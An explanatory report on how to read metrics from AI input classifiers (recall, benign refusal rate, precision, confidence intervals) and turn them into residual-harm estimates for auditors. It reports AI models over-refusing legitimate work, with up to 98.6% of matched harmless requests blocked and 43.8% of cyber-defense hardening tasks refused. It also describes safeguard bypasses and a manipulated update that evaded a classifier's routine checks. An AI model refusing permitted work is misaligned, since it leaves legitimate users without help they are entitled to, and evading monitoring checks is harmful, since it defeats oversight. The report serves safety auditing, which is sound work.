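# Pre-request classifier metrics as safety evidence for AI regulators and auditors

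## What a pre-request classifier does and what its metrics mean

A pre-request classifier, also called an input classifier or input filter, is an automated system that scores a request to an AI model before the model answers it. It can block the request, reroute it or escalate it for closer review. Companies that sell access to large language models, such as Anthropic and xAI, run these classifiers because a model that can help a biologist or a security engineer can also help someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a network. Training the model to refuse removes part of that risk, and the classifier adds a separate check.

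Developers report how often pre-request classifiers block ordinary users and what share of a set of attacks they catch, but a regulator or auditor usually wants to know how much harm from misuse remains with the safeguards in place (the residual harm). How much the reported numbers reveal about residual harm depends on exactly what the developer counted.

### The path of one request

Suppose a toxicology student asks Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, how a certain poison damages the liver. Before the model writes anything, a classifier checks the question and everything else the model will read, including memory, files and web search results. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

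The classifier turns all this into a score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the request if the score is above a threshold the developer has chosen. With the threshold at 0.7, the student's question passes and Fable 5 answers it, but with the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags it.

The system may then block the request, so that the student gets a refusal, or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. For Fable 5, the fallback is currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Some categories have no fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that on Opus 5.5, the system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default, but a business that connects its software to the model receives a refusal unless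 it has configured the fallback.

A "flagged" user may have received no answer or a somewhat weaker one. The number of flags can also undercount the weaker answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that after one fallback, the system may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so one flag may represent a dozen rerouted requests.

The remaining option is escalation, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested such a system at Anthropic in shadow deployment, meaning that it ran on live traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. Of every 10,000 exchanges, the first stage escalated about 550, and the whole system flagged about 5. That many false alarms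 are acceptable at the first stage because, in the design described in Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a user whose exchange is escalated notices no refusal. An auditor who receives a single "flag rate" for a two-stage system needs to know whether it describes the first stage or the whole system, since the two rates here differ by a factor of about 110.

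### What the classifier reads, and what the model refuses unaided

A classifier that reads only the request has to predict what the answer will contain. The filter described in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) works this way, rejecting certain classes of request, such as those about biological and chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues built what they call an exchange classifier, which first assesses the request alone and then keeps checking the answer against the request while the model writes. This helps with requests that look harmless until the answer appears. The safeguards on Fable 5 can also stop an answer midway, so a figure for Fable 5 as a whole is not strictly a figure for a pre-request classifier.

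A model can also refuse requests itself, without a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the layers one at a time on a sample of prompts from red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat safeguards in order to measure them). About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model without safety training. Ordinary refusal training lowered this to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

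About 84 in every 100 attacks failed against a model with no safeguards, so the last figure doesn't mean that the classifiers stop 99.5% of attacks. Those attacks probably failed because the attackers had reworded their questions so much that the answers were no longer very useful. On these figures, the input classifier cut successes from 14 to 2, or by about six in seven. This reduction is a fairer measure of what the classifier contributed, but it isn't the detection rate, which would also count flagged attacks that would have failed anyway.

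Published figures often measure the layers together. The Grok 4.1 card scored the input filter by itself, but the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from the same developer under its later name, SpaceXAI, gives a refusal accuracy of 97.9% on dangerous biology queries with every safeguard switched on. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. This is the best-known result for the company's first system, and it also measures the model and classifiers together.

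Usage logs can also merge classifier blocks with the model's own refusals. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that both return the same stop code, "refusal", and that a separate category field identifies the classifier. Anthropic's documentation for the earlier Claude 4 models listed the model's own refusals as ordinary text without that code. A count of "refusal" codes spanning that change would therefore rise even if the classifier had not changed.

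### Four outcomes and the metrics built from them

Every request is either harmful or benign, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass. Take 1,000 invented requests, 20 of them harmful, with the threshold at 0.5:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Benign | 14 (false positives) | 966 (true negatives) | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

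All the usual metrics are fractions of these cells.

| Metric | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful requests that the classifier flags | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Benign refusal rate (false positive rate) | Share of benign requests that it flags, where a flag means a block or a reroute | 14 / 980 = 1.4% |
| Flag rate | Share of all requests that it flags | 30 / 1,000 = 3% |
| Precision | Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 16 / 30 = 53% |
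| Prevalence | Share of all requests that are harmful | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |

Some developers report the false negative rate in place of recall. It is the remainder: 4 of 20, or 20%.

Recall and the benign refusal rate are each calculated from one row of the first table, so they do not change merely because harmful requests become rarer, whereas precision and the flag rate do. If the same 20 harmful requests were among 10,000 requests, the classifier would still catch 16, but it would also flag about 143 benign requests, and precision would drop from 53% to about 10%.

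Overall accuracy is misleading here. The classifier in the table is right 982 times in 1,000, but one that never flags anything would be right 980 times.

The flag rate and the benign refusal rate are easy to confuse, and developers do confuse them. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of all queries that the system refused, but Anthropic's summary of the paper calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. When harmful requests are very rare, the two rates are nearly equal, so the mistake probably matters little. In the table above, however, one is twice the other. The flag rate is the only one of the five metrics that a developer can measure directly from live traffic, because the others require someone to decide which requests were harmful.

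### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more benign ones. Here are the same 1,000 requests and the same classifier, at three settings:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 20) | Benign flagged (of 980) | Recall | Benign refusal rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 81 | 95% | 8.3% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 14 | 80% | 1.4% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% | 83% |

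If a developer quoted the recall from the top row and the benign refusal rate from the bottom row, the two figures together would not describe any real classifier.

A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also lowers recall, and how much recall is lost depends on the classifier. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off for tasks such as phishing screening rather than AI misuse, but the same arithmetic applies. With Claude as the scorer, a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate from 4% to 0.8%, while recall fell only from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, a setting meant to hold false positives to 1% left recall at 56.4%, which the researchers considered too low to deploy. A threshold of 0.5 is also not necessarily the best choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, two open safeguard models achieved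 their best combined score for precision and recall at a threshold of about 0.1.

A classifier can score perfectly on either recall or benign refusal rate without being able to tell harmful requests from benign ones. If it flags everything, its recall is 100%, and if it flags nothing, its benign refusal rate is zero. The Grok 4.1 model card reports the filter's false negative rate (3% on restricted biology, 20% when the request also contains a prompt injection) but not its false positive rate, so the filter may be precise, or it may flag a large share of all biology requests.

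It is harder to spot when paired numbers come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues report that red-teamers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain. They also report that classifiers raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Both results are accurate, but they come from different classifiers, as the paper discloses. The prototype the red-teamers tested refused about 44% of traffic. The version with the 0.38-point increase came later and used different training data and thresholds, and the evidence for its robustness came from automated tests.

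The remedy is to fix either the false positive rate or recall and report the other at the same threshold. For the later version, Sharma and colleagues capped the false positive rate on two public sets of prompts and chose the thresholds with the highest recall under those caps. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for several of their classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, reports recall both at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold derived from legitimate replies alone. Setting the threshold without looking at the attacks also prevents anyone from tuning it to inflate recall.

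### How sure a measured rate is

The 80% recall above rests on 20 harmful requests. Another 20 of the same kind might have given 70% or 90%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this: it is a range computed by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true rate 95% of the time. The common approximation for a measured rate p in n trials is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 98% for 16 caught out of 20, and 77.5% to 82.5% for 800 out of 1,000. Sharma and colleagues used this approximation for their error bars. They reported an increase of 0.38 points, or 19 of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant.

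A comparison based on small counts can be unreliable even when the number of trials is large. Cunningham and colleagues logged 13 high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions) in 695,000 red-teaming queries against the older design, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older system's, but a standard 95% interval for a count of 2 runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, or from 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand queries, which includes the older system's rate of 0.019. The exchange classifier may well be better, but those two counts don't establish it.

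The formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because it returns an interval from zero to zero. The rule of three covers this case. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could therefore be up to about 3% after 100 trials with no misses, and up to about 0.1% after 3,000. xAI reports a false negative rate of 0.00 for its filter on restricted chemistry but does not give the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, the true rate on such prompts could be 3%. With 1,000, it could be 0.3%, or slightly more, because a handful of misses would also round to 0.00.

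The rule assumes independent trials, but the attempts in an attack set are seldom independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests may behave more like ten trials than three hundred, in which case zero misses is consistent with a miss rate of over 25% instead of 1%. Sharma and colleagues tested their later classifiers on a held-out set of 5,681 attempts, all aimed at ten underlying questions. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* handles the problem properly by resampling the 24 groups of related requests behind its 192 legitimate test replies, so that near-copies don't count as independent evidence.

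### Why auditors see these numbers

Regulators and auditors see recall and refusal rates largely because these metrics are easy to measure, repeatable and comparable between versions. Once a developer has built a labelled set of requests, running a new classifier over it takes little besides computing time, whereas testing the final system of Cunningham and colleagues took over 1,700 hours of human red-teaming. A second party with the same set and threshold can check the result. Successive versions can also be compared in one table, as in that paper, which lists refusals, vulnerabilities found and compute use for four systems. The comparison holds only while the test stays the same. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI discovered that a settings error had limited the refusal scores in its earlier cards to English prompts. The new figures cover six languages, and xAI warns against comparing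 them directly with the old ones.

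## From classifier metrics to an estimate of residual harm

A request that gets past the classifier has not yet harmed anyone. The model may refuse it or give a useless answer, and even a useful answer may never lead to damage. One way to estimate residual harm is to multiply these steps together:

residual harm = N × m × u × d × S

- N is the number of harmful requests in a given period.
- m is the share of them that the classifier misses, or 1 minus recall.
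- u is the share of missed requests that the model then answers usefully.
- d is the chance of harm that each useful answer adds, compared with what the person could have done without it.
- S is severity, the size of the harm if it happens, in deaths, dollars or some other unit.

Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests a day, all for help with the same kind of fraud. The classifier misses 5% of them, and the model gives useful answers to 40% of those it misses. Each useful answer adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful fraud, which costs the victim $1 million. Residual harm is then 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.0001 × $1,000,000, or $200 a day. If the added chance were 1 in 1,000, residual harm would be $2,000 a day with the same classifier.

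Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break risk down in a similar way. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They count whole attacks, whereas a classifier counts requests. The simple product doesn't account for the fact that one person may send many of the 100 requests, try again after a block, or need dozens of answers before any of them is dangerous.

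The factors can also change together. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that AI increased the risk in seven. All four of Murray and colleagues' factors contributed to the increase. A more capable model could therefore raise residual harm even if recall stayed the same. The researchers don't yet recommend using their exact numbers for decisions.

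### Which factor each metric informs

| Measurement | What it informs |
|---|---|
| Recall | m, for requests like those in the test set |
| Benign refusal rate | No factor |
| Flag rate | No factor by itself |
| Precision | No factor by itself, but precision × number of flags gives the number of harmful requests caught |
| Success rate of red-teamers against the whole system | m × u, for the red-teamers' requests |
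| Tests of what the model can do | Part of d |
| Incident records and expert judgement about attackers | N, d and S |

The benign refusal rate measures how often the safeguard refuses ordinary users' benign requests. It cannot be used to estimate any of the factors because it doesn't count harmful requests. A developer who lowers it by raising the threshold also increases m.

Recall informs a factor in the estimate, but catching an attack prompt isn't the same as preventing harm. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 40 answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful and found that only 3 (7.5%, 95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 20%) met a stricter standard of actionable harm. A developer who took u from the automated grades could overstate it more than tenfold.

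An auditor also needs u for the requests the classifier misses, not for harmful requests in general. Wording that gets past the classifier may raise u by also getting past the model's own training, or lower it by garbling the question.

The product also leaves out flagged requests that a weaker fallback model answers. If that model gives useful help, the estimate needs a separate term for those requests.

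### A service with 10 million requests a day

Now suppose that the 100 harmful requests arrive among 10 million requests a day, and that the benign refusal rate is 0.05%. Here is one day at two levels of recall:

| | Recall 95% | Recall 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 40 |
| Benign requests flagged | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Total flags | about 5,095 | about 5,060 |
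| Flag rate | 0.0510% | 0.0506% |
| Precision | 1.9% | 1.2% |

When recall falls to 60%, misses rise from 5 to 40. If the other factors stay the same, residual harm is eight times as large, but the flag rate barely changes. The number of flags drops by 35 a day, while chance alone would make it vary by about 70 from day to day, and real traffic varies much more than that. Even with perfectly steady traffic, detecting the drop would take about a month of counts both before and after the change. A rise in the benign refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.05035% would offset the drop.

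Reading the flagged requests would help a little, because the number of true flags falls from 95 to 60 a day. But it would fall by the same amount if recall stayed at 95% and harmful requests dropped from 100 to 63 a day, which would be an improvement. To distinguish lower recall from fewer harmful requests, someone has to estimate how many harmful requests passed unflagged, which is harder than reading the flagged ones.

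Shire and Kim (2026) produced a hidden failure of this sort in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They studied classifiers that read a model's internal activity, keeping each classifier and its threshold fixed while the model changed. When ordinary updates made the threshold unsuitable, they usually raised the false positive rate, at worst from about 1% to 15%, which a count of flags would reveal. But in three of five runs, an attacker who controlled the update reduced detection of one category of harm without triggering either of two routine checks, one of which estimated the false positive rate. Testing the classifier on labelled harmful prompts exposed the failure, but the researchers added that test only afterwards.

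A precision of 2% may look like a sign of a broken classifier, but here it mostly reflects how rare harmful requests are. With prevalence π, recall r and benign refusal rate f, the formula in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, becomes

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The classifier in the example is 1,900 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a benign one (0.95 / 0.0005). But there are about 100,000 benign requests for every harmful one, so the ratio would have to be about 100,000 for half the flags to be correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives this limit for tools that predict violent re-arrest. Even at a prevalence of 1%, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be correct.

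Because developers rarely know the prevalence precisely, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision over a plausible range of values. For the service above, 10 harmful requests a day would give a precision of 0.2%, and 1,000 would give 16%. Low precision means that the classifier flags many benign users for each attack it catches. Whether this is acceptable depends on how a flag affects the user and how much harm it prevents.

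### When some misses matter far more than others

Recall gives every harmful request the same weight. Suppose that out of 10,000 harmful requests, 9,990 are for help with petty fraud and 10 are for help with a weapon. Each missed fraud request leads to $100 of harm on average, and each missed weapons request to $1 million. These figures already combine u, d and S.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
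|---|---|---|
| Fraud requests missed | 495 | 4,000 |
| Weapons requests missed | 5 | 0 |
| Recall | 95% | 60% |
| Residual harm | $5.05 million | $0.4 million |
| Share of potential harm prevented | 54% | 96% |

Classifier A has much better recall but leaves more than twelve times as much harm. The 9,495 fraud requests it catches would together have caused $949,500 of harm, which is less than a single missed weapons request would cause. An auditor can avoid being misled by recall by calculating the product separately for each kind of harm and then adding the results.

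Published averages can hide gaps this large. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama 3, an open model from Meta, caught an average of 74% of attacks across twelve families, but only 0.2% of the attacks in one family. If people seeking weapons mostly used that kind of attack, the 74% average would be almost irrelevant.

Nobody has a reliable table of severities. As Anthropic acknowledges, developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and experts disagree when they have to give a single rating. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral researchers rated answers to 173 dangerous scientific questions. Their agreement on overall harmfulness was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much higher when they judged separately how usable an answer was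 (0.81) and how much it added to public knowledge (0.77). This supports estimating the factors one at a time.

The score that Li and colleagues build from these ratings is still not an estimate of harm. It multiplies the severity of the question, from 1 to 5, by the combined rating of the answer, and gives zero for a refusal. The most severe question therefore counts only five times as much as the mildest, whereas real harms can differ by a factor of a million. The score also adds usability and novelty instead of multiplying them. A fully usable answer with the lowest novelty rating still gets five-eighths of the maximum for its question, whereas the residual-harm product is zero for an answer that adds nothing.

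### What the person could have found elsewhere

The factor d is the chance of harm with the answer minus the chance without it. If a would-be attacker has a 3% chance of success with the answer and a 2% chance using a search engine and an open model instead, d is 1%. Several sources compare a model with existing alternatives in this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the idea to the release of open models and uses the term "marginal risk".

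In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the expected deaths, with and without advanced AI help, from an individual or very small group engineering a virus that starts an epidemic. He estimated about 2,000 deaths a year without that help, and about 14,000 with a hypothetical AI that had no safeguards and could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning. The AI therefore adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

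Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, a factor of about 250. Measuring recall to another decimal place would not narrow that range. The product is more reliable for comparing two versions of a safeguard, because the uncertain factors cancel if they are the same for both. An auditor who doesn't know d can still conclude that eight times as many misses means about eight times as much harm.

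The counterfactual was central to a dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that other models offered the same capability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that later tests confirmed this. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If so, d was close to zero, and the bypass caused little residual harm even though the safeguards failed.

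Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign coding requests than before. By Anthropic's own reasoning, blocking the technique at this rate prevents very little harm. The system also sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the flaws.

An auditor has good reasons to examine such an argument closely. Developers benefit from a low estimate, and Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they often contest the severity of the bypasses outside researchers bring them. A comparison based on a few answers also doesn't show what else the same bypass might unlock, though Anthropic's proposed severity scale does score the breadth of a bypass separately from the gain in capability.

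The baseline can also change quickly. SecurityBrief UK describes an example from Anthropic's draft framework in which finding a software flaw would have been a major gain for an attacker before the flaw's public disclosure but no gain afterwards, because scanners and existing models could then find it. Showing that each fact in an answer is public is also not enough, since a model that combines scattered facts into a working plan may help even if it reveals nothing secret. Li and colleagues therefore also rate how hard it would be to combine the facts.

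Comparing a model only with existing alternatives can understate risk when several developers do it. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with either of two equivalent models. Each developer can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would not change the risk, even though the two models together have tripled it. A regulator responsible for the whole market should therefore also ask for a comparison with no such model available. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline with no AI assistant. Many assessments use neither baseline. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

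### Writing a claim that evidence could refute

An auditor cannot compare "the classifier catches 95% of attacks" with a tolerable level of harm. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that safeguard measurements can guide release decisions once there are thresholds for a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues set out to defend the claim that, with safeguards in place, an assistant's expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold T. They specify the attacker as a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

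A testable claim can take this form: with *this system version* handling *this traffic* over *this period*, misuse by *these actors* adds no more than *this level* of *this harm*. For the fraud example, a developer might fill it in as follows:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Money lost to fraud, beyond what the same people would have stolen without any AI assistant |
| Actors | People with no specialist training and less than $30,000 |
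| System version | Model 3.2 with its input classifier at a threshold of 0.5 and no fallback |
| Traffic | All requests through the app and the developer interface, in every language |
| Period | 90 days from 1 January 2027 |
| Tolerated level | $45,000 in expected losses |

Whoever sets the tolerated level of harm should specify whether it is an average or a limit on the chance of something worse. An expected loss of $45,000 could mean many small frauds or a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $45 million. For rare disasters, a probability is often clearer. Murray and colleagues state their results as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage, and cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

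An auditor can work backwards from a claim in this form to the recall it requires. A limit of $45,000 over 90 days is $500 a day. In the fraud example, each missed request costs $40 on average (0.4 × 0.0001 × $1,000,000), so the limit allows 12.5 misses a day. With 100 harmful requests a day, recall must be at least 87.5%. A recall of 95% would leave $18,000 of expected losses over the period, and 60% would leave $144,000. If harmful requests doubled to 200 a day, the required recall would rise to 93.75%.

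## Checking a refusal rate on benign traffic

A benign refusal rate cannot show whether a classifier reaches the recall that a claim requires. An auditor still has to check it, because a rate that looks low may hide the people whom the classifier blocks most. The checks, in order, are:

1. Did the developer count requests, conversations, sessions or users?
2. Whose traffic was in the sample?
3. How did the developer establish that the traffic was benign?
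4. Is the figure a level, a rise over a baseline or a flag rate?
5. Does it include the model's own refusals?

### The unit and the sample

Suppose 1,000 people each hold 10 conversations of 10 requests, and the classifier flags 50 of the 100,000 requests. That is 0.05% of requests. If each flag falls in a different conversation, 0.5% of conversations are flagged, and if each falls on a different person, 5% of users are flagged. A per-session figure therefore can't be compared with a per-request figure unless the developer also says how many requests a session contains. One such per-session figure is the fallback rate of under 5% for Fable 5 that Tech Jack Solutions attributes to Anthropic.

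The sample matters as much as the unit. Sharma and colleagues drew their 5,000 conversations from people using the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app. This excludes businesses that connect their own software to the model, and an auditor would expect those to include many drug companies and security firms. Rates may also come to differ between accounts. According to its help page for Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic is adding "a range of account trust signals" to its safeguards so that they block fewer legitimate requests. A new customer might then face a higher refusal rate than the average.

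Blocking requests also changes the traffic. A chemist who keeps getting refusals may leave, and the measured rate then falls even though the classifier hasn't changed. Shadow deployment avoids this, but it misses the repeated attempts that a real refusal would provoke, each of which could add another flag.

### How anyone knows the traffic was benign

The easiest approach is to treat all live traffic as benign, as Sharma and colleagues did with their 5,000 conversations. This counts correct blocks as mistaken refusals, an error that is small in absolute terms but can be large relative to a very low refusal rate. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier blocked half of those, correct blocks would add 0.05 percentage points to the measured rate.

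A developer can instead have a language model pick out the benign requests. Sharma and colleagues used roughly this method to build a set of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. They describe the queries as benign, but the filter in their appendix checked only whether a conversation was about chemistry. Some of the refusals on this set may therefore have been correct.

There is much less doubt that exam questions are benign. The classifiers in the same paper had a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. The researchers attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret difficult technical material, and found that larger classifiers generally did better at the same level of robustness. Few people send exam questions to a chatbot, so neither figure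 is a rate that users experience, but the figures suggest that the classifiers make more mistakes as the chemistry becomes more advanced.

### Levels, rises and the model's own refusals

On the 1,000 chemistry conversations, the model alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. A developer could truthfully report 3.6% as the refusal rate before adding classifiers, 3.4 percentage points as the increase, or about 7% as the rate afterwards, which is what a chemist using the product experiences.

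A fourth number, the classifiers' own flag rate, lies between 3.4% and about 7%, depending on how many of the requests the model refused would also have triggered a classifier. A rise in the refusal rate leaves out this overlap, so it can make a classifier look less strict than its flag rate would.

The word "absolute" also matters when a developer reports a rise in the refusal rate. If the rate is 1%, an absolute rise of 0.38 percentage points raises it to 1.38%, whereas a relative rise of 0.38% raises it to 1.0038%.

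### Anthropic's 0.38% and 0.05%

The 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues reports "an absolute 0.38% increase in production-traffic refusals". In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues cited this as "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic" and called their own flag rate of 0.05% substantially lower. In Anthropic's summary of the newer work, the 0.38% became an increase in refusals "on harmless queries". The checks show how little the two figures have in common:

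| Check | 0.38% (2025) | 0.05% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 random conversations from Free and Pro users | Traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
| Evidence that it was benign | None | None |
| Type of figure | Rise over the model without classifiers | Flag rate in shadow deployment |
| Model's own refusals | Subtracted as the baseline | Not counted |
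| What the classifier targets | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The difference in units alone could account for the gap. If each flag fell in a different conversation and the average conversation contained 7.6 queries, flagging 0.05% of queries would mean flagging 0.38% of conversations. Other differences work in the opposite direction by raising the newer classifier's flag rate. It covers more kinds of weapon, and its rate includes requests the model would have refused anyway.

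The older figure is also imprecise. If the classifiers could only add refusals, 19 of the 5,000 conversations changed from answered to refused, and the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.21% to 0.55%. This interval excludes zero, which seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that the rise was not statistically significant.

The likely explanation is that Anthropic compared the two refusal rates as if they came from separate samples. If the model alone refused 50 conversations (1%) and the system with classifiers refused 69 (1.38%), the interval for the difference, assuming separate samples of 5,000, would run from about −0.05 to 0.8 percentage points, which includes zero. But both systems handled the same conversations, so an auditor should ask for two more informative numbers: how many conversations were refused only with the classifiers, and how many only without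 them. "Not statistically significant" also doesn't mean that the rise was zero, since on either calculation it could have been 0.5 points.

Measuring a rate as low as 0.05% requires a much larger sample. Among 5,000 requests, a classifier with that rate would flag two or three. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 flags, or 192,000 requests. A month of traffic to a popular model should easily provide that many, so the main uncertainty is what the 0.05% measures.

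Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison themselves. They built their own version of the 2025 design, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The improvement then depends heavily on the choice of older figure:

| Older figure | What it describes | Reduction to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.073% | The 2025 design as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 32% |
| 0.38% | Rise with the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers | 87% |
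| 1.74% | The 2025 method applied to the wider range of weapons | 97% |

The 0.073% figure is the closest to a like-for-like comparison because it uses the same unit and covers the same range of weapons, although the systems ran at different times. The paper is also inconsistent about the source of its newest figure, 0.05%. The main text attributes it to a month of shadow deployment, but the appendix says the compared rates come from the first week after each system's deployment. Two intermediate designs in the same comparison had lower refusal rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system used less compute and did better in red-teaming.

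### What a public benchmark predicts

Before deployment, a developer has to set the threshold using data other than its future traffic. The rebuilt 2025 design and the first exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, respectively. Their refusal rates in use therefore differed by almost a factor of two.

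Both production rates were below 0.1%, so the public set overstated the burden on users in this case. On a service with more chemists, the set could understate it. It's unclear whether the 0.1% figure covers only benign requests, because the paper calls it a refusal rate, a flag rate and a false positive rate in different places.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a much larger failure of this kind in probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Schwarz trained probes on five open models and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests from a general collection. With the thresholds unchanged, he then tested the probes on 250 challenging but harmless prompts from XSTest, a public test set, and on 70 harmless requests that were each matched with a harmful request on the same topic. For example, analysing malware during an authorised investigation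 and adapting it for an attack involve much of the same vocabulary.

The probes blocked between 0% and 1.2% of the XSTest prompts but between 68.6% and 98.6% of the matched harmless requests. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked none of the 250 XSTest prompts and 69 of the 70 matched requests. The exact 95% confidence intervals for those two rates are 0% to 1.5% and 92.3% to 100%, so chance can't explain the gap. The probes had learned to recognise dangerous topics, which all the matched requests were about.

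Schwarz also tried three other types of probe. They blocked no more than 21.4% of the matched harmless requests, but they caught only 20% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. Training on matched pairs worked much better. For the three models he tried this on, the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was between 3.6% and 11.4% on held-out pairs. This suggests that the original training examples were too easy, and that the models contained the information needed to tell the requests apart.

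The set deliberately contains only requests that are close to harmful ones, so the 98.6% doesn't estimate what ordinary users would experience. Language models wrote the requests and Schwarz reviewed them alone, although an automated judge later agreed with his labels on 94.2% of individual requests across all his matched sets. An auditor can still conclude from the study that a false positive rate near zero on one benchmark, even one meant to be difficult, doesn't show that the classifier will allow legitimate work on the topics it screens for.

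### Groups that an average hides

An overall rate of 0.05% limits the rate for a large group of users, but the rate for a small group can be much higher. If biologists send 1% of all requests, a classifier could flag up to 5% of theirs without exceeding the overall rate. If they send 0.1%, it could flag half.

Scale, an AI data and evaluation company, measured refusals in one such group. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes 2,390 real interactions between language models and participants in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the time, with large differences between tasks:

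| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The 12.2% refusal rate is an average across tasks with very different rates. A team that used the models only to read logs would have had no requests refused, while a team trying to harden its servers would have had almost half refused. The rate also excludes answers that were too vague to act on, so the share of unhelpful responses was higher than 12.2%.

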